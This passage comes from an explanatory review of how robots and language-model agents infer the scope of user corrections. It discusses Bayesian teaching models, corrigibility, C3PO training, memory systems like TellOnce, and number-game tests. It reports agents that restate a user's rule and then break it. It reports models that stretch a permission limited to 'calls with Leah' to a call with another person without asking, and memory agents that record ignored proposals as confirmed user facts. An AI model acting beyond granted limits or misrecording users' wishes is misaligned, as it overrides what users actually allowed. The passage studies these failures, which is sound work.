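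The ranking is based on losses averaged over everything the owner might have objected to, and it can reverse for a particular objection. If the owner objected to the wet mug, the literal robot with a teaching owner has an expected loss of 1.68, because that owner probably means N. The expected loss is 1.40 for the pedagogic robot with an owner who only reacted.

Milli and Dragan also tested the pairings on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of them dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. The robots had to work out which of the three colors were safe, out of eight possible combinations.

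As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. But with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly, which shouldn't happen if the model of teaching is right.

Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

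Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's guesses about the colors were no more accurate. They explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations and two possible causes. One model makes the observations four times as probable as the other does, but applying Bayes' rule to it gives the true causes a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper's formula for the second figure has an exponent of 3 where it should have 2, and as printed it would reverse the result.) The first model does better on acts that already reveal the cause, and worse on the ambiguous act. A robot could likewise become very good at predicting when its owner complains without getting any better at telling M from B.

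Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach, rather than giving robots more elaborate theories of teachers. For corrections, the robot could tell its owner how it interprets remarks, so that the owner can choose words that suit a literal listener.

### What one round of mutual reasoning gains

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue for the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic. They show that a literal robot can be impossible to correct in time. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and a person and a robot take turns placing the remaining two. One target shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

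Suppose the person wants the first shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability b. The person places a block at the side. Someone building the second shape would do this half the time, so the literal robot's belief in the first shape rises only to

2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, and the robot puts the last block on top. Placing the first block on top instead would also spoil the shape. The person therefore cannot stop the robot from building the wrong thing, however rational the robot believes they are.

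One round of mutual reasoning removes this ceiling. The pragmatic robot considers what a person would do if they knew how a literal robot responds. Someone who wants the second shape would put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape, and as the person approaches full rationality, the robot's belief in that shape approaches 1, whatever its prior. The calculation is also fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions.

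The result depends on strong assumptions. Each goal must have its own signal, sending it must carry no penalty for the person, and the person and the robot must start from the same known prior. Even then, certainty comes only in the limit of full rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

One answer to the worry raised by Milli and Dragan is that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block example supports this for people with unusual goals but not on average. A perfect result scores 2, and a result with one block wrong scores 0. If b is 0.1 and the person signals as expected, the pragmatic robot averages 2.0 and the literal robot 1.8. If the person builds without thinking about signals, the literal robot still averages 1.8, but the pragmatic robot falls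 to 1.1 because it misreads half of the people who want the common shape.

However, the literal robot fails everyone who wants the rare shape, whatever they do, while the pragmatic robot serves all of them. People who want the common shape can also learn to put their block on top. Which robot is better therefore depends partly on whether the average result matters more than making sure every user can get what they want.

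The correction about the mug usually fails to meet the paper's conditions. An owner reacting to one wet mug would say "Don't do that" whichever of the three rules was right, so the robot can't tell from the remark which one is, and the owner may not have time for a more precise sentence. A robot that despite this reasoned as if the owner were fully rational would become certain of N, as it did earlier with a very large α. A calm owner who can see a wet mug, a wet vase and a dry book at once comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because objecting to any one of them takes the same effort.

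## How language models generalize a single correction

Language models can over-generalize a correction even when its scope is explicit. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that a model with feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its prompt also changed its answers to unrelated requests. Ambiguity might explain this for a correction like "Don't do that", but here the user explicitly limited the feedback to emails to their boss.

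Stephan and colleagues tested a small model, Mistral-7B, on 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some situations. Their remedy, C3PO, turns each piece of feedback into training data. For example, given the feedback that answers to Python coding questions should contain only code, GPT-4 first lists kinds of request to which it might apply, then writes two sets of prompts. In-scope prompts, such as a request to write a queue in Python, call for the new behavior. Near-scope prompts, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular, only look related. A third set, out-of-scope prompts, comes from an existing collection and includes unrelated questions, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

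The model answers all of these as it normally would, and revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training then minimizes

loss = L_prefer(in scope) + λ₁ × L_keep(out of scope) + λ₂ × L_keep(near scope)

L_prefer falls as the model comes to favor its revised answers over its original ones. L_keep falls as the model reproduces its original answers, and the two λs set how much weight this gets.

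The table's first column of numbers shows how much better the answers followed the feedback where it applied. The second shows how much the same aspect of the answers changed where it should not have.

| Method | Where the feedback applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| the same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| training to imitate the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
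| the same, plus prompts where nothing should change | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports a 30% reduction in over-generalization. In the detailed results, over-generalization falls from 0.503 with prompting to 0.150, a drop of 35 percentage points, or 70% in relative terms. The abstract's 30% therefore probably refers to percentage points.

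Having the model reason first halved the unwanted changes but also removed much of the wanted change, so it mostly replaced over-generalization with under-generalization. Preference training on in-scope prompts alone did worst. The Bayesian account suggests that this is because every example in that training set fits both the intended rule and the broader rule "always do this", so nothing rules out the broader one. The near-scope prompts show where the rule stops, as teachers in the rectangle game did by marking points just outside the edge.

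GPT-4 drew these boundaries, wrote half of the feedback and graded most of the answers. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned the scope GPT-4 set, which may differ from what a user with unusual preferences would intend.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues' tests of the TellOnce memory system showed that a coding agent can know a rule and still break it. They also ran a diagnostic to measure how often this happens. In about two months of one user's conversations with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which the user had corrected an agent. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing. The task prompts didn't state the user's preference. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

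| What the agent had besides the task | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| nothing | 31.6% |
| memories of past corrections, retrieved by a system called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| all 29 rules | 55.0% |
| relevant rules with a stated scope and a check on the result | 70.1% |

The difference between the second row and the fourth may partly reflect corrections that Mem0 failed to retrieve. But retrieval can't explain why agents failed 45% of checks when given every rule, and selecting the relevant rules for them didn't help. In some of these failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then finished the task without following it. Compliance rose only when the rules came with explicit criteria and something checked the agent's work against them. The diagnostic made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

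When the relevant rule was in the prompt, the agent didn't have to infer its scope, so better inference would not have helped. From the outside, all of the failures still look like under-generalization, because the agent did something the user had objected to before. The diagnostic, like the violation rate in the main tests, provides little evidence about over-generalization.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a record of a failed software call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Even the narrowest reading of the error covers that exact call, so the models' behavior was under-generalization in its most extreme form.

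Gumaan separated two possible causes, the call's presence in the text and the message that it had failed, by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect, and the error message made little difference. In the program-repair task, the error message did push models slightly away from the failed code, but their tendency to copy text in their context was much stronger.

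The remedies that worked fit this explanation. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce it. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. The failures were software errors rather than a person's objections, and much larger models may behave differently. Still, for a small model, a note such as "the last spot would have left a ring" may be safer than one that quotes the forbidden action.

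### Scope as a label

The TellOnce system must determine a correction's scope before enforcing it. It first checks the user's message alone for signs of a correction, and errs towards finding one. It then uses the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what is still acceptable, and supports its interpretation with exact quotations from the user. Finally, it compares the result with its existing rules, and adds a rule, revises one or stores nothing. If it still can't identify what a word like "that" refers to, it searches the session for up to five relevant excerpts and tries once more.

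The ambiguity in some rules becomes apparent only when the system tries to write a check for them. It keeps these rules inactive, so the agent never sees them and nothing enforces them. A rule that is clear but hard to check remains visible to the agent as guidance.

This caution prevents overly broad rules, which could block actions or force revisions in every later task that seemed to match. But the policy depends on violations doing little harm. With the priors from the mug example, ignoring "Don't do that" for the wet vase is the better choice only if a violation does less than a quarter as much harm as a needless refusal.

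Zhou and colleagues tested this step separately with 192 instructions, which they made by phrasing each of 24 behaviors in eight ways. The phrasings varied whether the instruction should last, where it applied and whether it was clear when it took effect.

| Kind of instruction | Right decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| for the current task only | store nothing | 48 of 48 |
| lasting, but unclear when it takes effect | wait | 24 of 24 |
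| lasting and clear | store a rule | 113 of 120 |

The system never stored a rule it shouldn't have but failed to store seven it should have, so these errors were all under-generalizations. It got the decision, the scope and the triggering condition all correct in 175 of the 192 cases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the original model, that number fell to 160, and the system no longer waited on six of the 24 unclear instructions.

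These are good results, but the instructions either stated their scope or deliberately left it out. The test shows that a model can read a scope from words, which is easier than inferring one from a bare objection. In a different experiment, a model playing a user to generate corrections recognized 95% of the moments when five real researchers had objected to something. It identified the preference behind the objection only 67% of the time, which suggests how much harder the inference is.

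Choosing among stored rules also gets harder as they accumulate. With 47 rules, the system found 93% of those relevant to a task, and 85% of the rules it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, the figures fell to 80% and 70%. Missing more relevant rules means more under-generalization, and giving the agent more rules that don't apply creates more chances to over-generalize.

Other memory systems use similar labels. *MindMemOS*, for example, sorts corrections into temporary, situation-specific and lasting ones. It finds corrections by looking back over recent conversations, even if the user never mentioned the agent's memory, and stores the situation-specific ones with the conditions under which they apply.

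*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Bayesian models. It describes memory as the assistant's belief about a user whose preferences change, and each new remark should update that belief by Bayes' rule. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. For example, a record may limit a request for oat milk to one delivery, or note that the user has since withdrawn a preference for spicy food. But the equations are only a rationale for the design. A language model writes the records as text, and the system calculates no probabilities.

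A record with a single scope resembles a learner that keeps only its most probable rule, so it can't represent a robot that is fairly sure about the vase but unsure about the book. But the records of Lu and colleagues keep the evidence attached to each claim, and the system rewrites its memory from the original conversations whenever they change. It could therefore correct a scope later if it had misread the remark.

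### Instructions that spread beyond their limits

Storing the right scope doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when an assistant proposes a standing arrangement and the user accepts it with a limit. In one case, the assistant offered to turn on video for all future calls, and the user agreed "for calls with Leah only." Later the user asked for a call with Leah and, in a separate test, for a call with an editor called Priya.

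With the full conversation available, all four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with Priya without asking. One of the three, DeepSeek-Flash, referred to the restriction while applying the arrangement to the wrong person. These three over-generalized a permission instead of a prohibition, so they did too much rather than too little.

On the full benchmark, an agent got credit for a pair of requests only if it acted on the one inside the limit and asked about the one outside it. The best score without added help was 0.43, by DeepSeek-Flash with the full conversation. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.07 under the same conditions. An agent that always acted or always asked would score zero, so a low score doesn't show which error an agent made. The Leah case is therefore clearer evidence of over-generalization than the averages are. The models tested were small or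 inexpensive, and stronger models may do better.

Part of the problem was again that the agents had trouble using information they already had. When Chen and colleagues gave the models only a list of the assistant's proposals, DeepSeek-Flash scored 0.12. Its score rose to 0.42 when they added what the user had agreed to, but fell to 0.33 when they also added guidance on how to act on that information.

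The agents also misread silence as approval. When a user had ignored a proposal and changed the subject, the four models, given the full conversation, were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry it out later than if nobody had proposed it. When Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents with their own memory systems, kept an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

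In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't respond to another 24%. A learner with a model of the user would estimate how likely each reaction was if the user agreed with the proposal, and how likely if they didn't. The agents Chen and colleagues tested responded in much the same way to implicit acceptance as to no response.

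### Tests of the size principle

None of these experiments shows whether a language model favors narrow rules because of how its examples were generated. The closest tests use Tenenbaum's number game, in which a computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule and the player judges which other numbers the program would produce. The program draws its examples from numbers that fit the rule, so sampling is strong.

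Suppose the program produces 93, 43, 83 and 53. The rules "ends in 3" and "odd" cover ten and fifty of the numbers up to 100, the same sizes as M and B in the mug example. The size principle favors the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625 to one, and people also strongly prefer it.

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave such problems to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, and added a version with cities. Without further help, the models showed little sign of the size principle and usually answered yes. Llama-3-8B over-generalized, accepting 85% of the numbers it was asked about, compared with 24% for people.

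The results changed when the prompt listed the properties of each number, for example that 64 is even, a square and a power of 2. Most models then moved towards the narrowest rule as they saw more examples, and GPT-4o closely matched people. GPT-4o already knew nearly all of these properties, so the list helped by giving it a reason to consider them as possible rules. The five-year-olds who accepted "some of the horses" may also have lacked a reason to consider the alternatives. An agent's reading of a correction could likewise depend on whether anything in its prompt leads it to consider the alternatives.

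*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found the opposite error in o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which rarely generalized from a single number. After seeing 10, people considered both nearby numbers and rules such as multiples of 5, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 10. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

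Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best predicted each set of answers. In the table, 0 would be a perfect match.

| Version of the model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| without priors, using only the rule that best explains the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fits o1-mini best. Without priors that favor broader rules, a learner that has seen only the number 10 settles on a rule that covers nothing else, so it under-generalizes. A version without the size principle fits people's answers slightly better, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that people apply the principle only partly.

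All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results show which errors are possible rather than how current models behave. Neither study varied how the examples were chosen. An experimenter could test whether a model accounts for this by showing it the same four numbers twice, once as the program's output and once as the model's own guesses that the program confirmed. A model that narrowed its conclusion equally in both cases would also infer too much from corrections of its own actions.

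Models may generalize without weighing a list of rules. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) studied how small models continue a list of four related words, such as four birds. The researchers could largely predict the change in a model's internal state by averaging its representations of the four words and then strengthening the features that usually matter when things have something in common. The same adjustment worked for many categories, so the models didn't seem to build a new set of candidate rules for each one.

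If a model only averaged, three objections to the same mug would have the same effect as one, whereas under the size principle each objection would strengthen the case for a narrow rule. Lepori and colleagues always used four examples in their main analyses, so they didn't test whether the number of examples matters.

Memory systems for agents mostly classify a correction's scope from the user's wording and don't model why the user spoke. The TellOnce system leaves its stored rules unchanged when the user says nothing or gives a reply such as "Looks good", which contains no correction. If an agent leaves temporary files behind in five projects and the user objects only in the fifth, the four earlier silences are evidence that the rule may apply only to that project. TellOnce can use the user's words to determine the scope, but it has no step that takes those silences into account.
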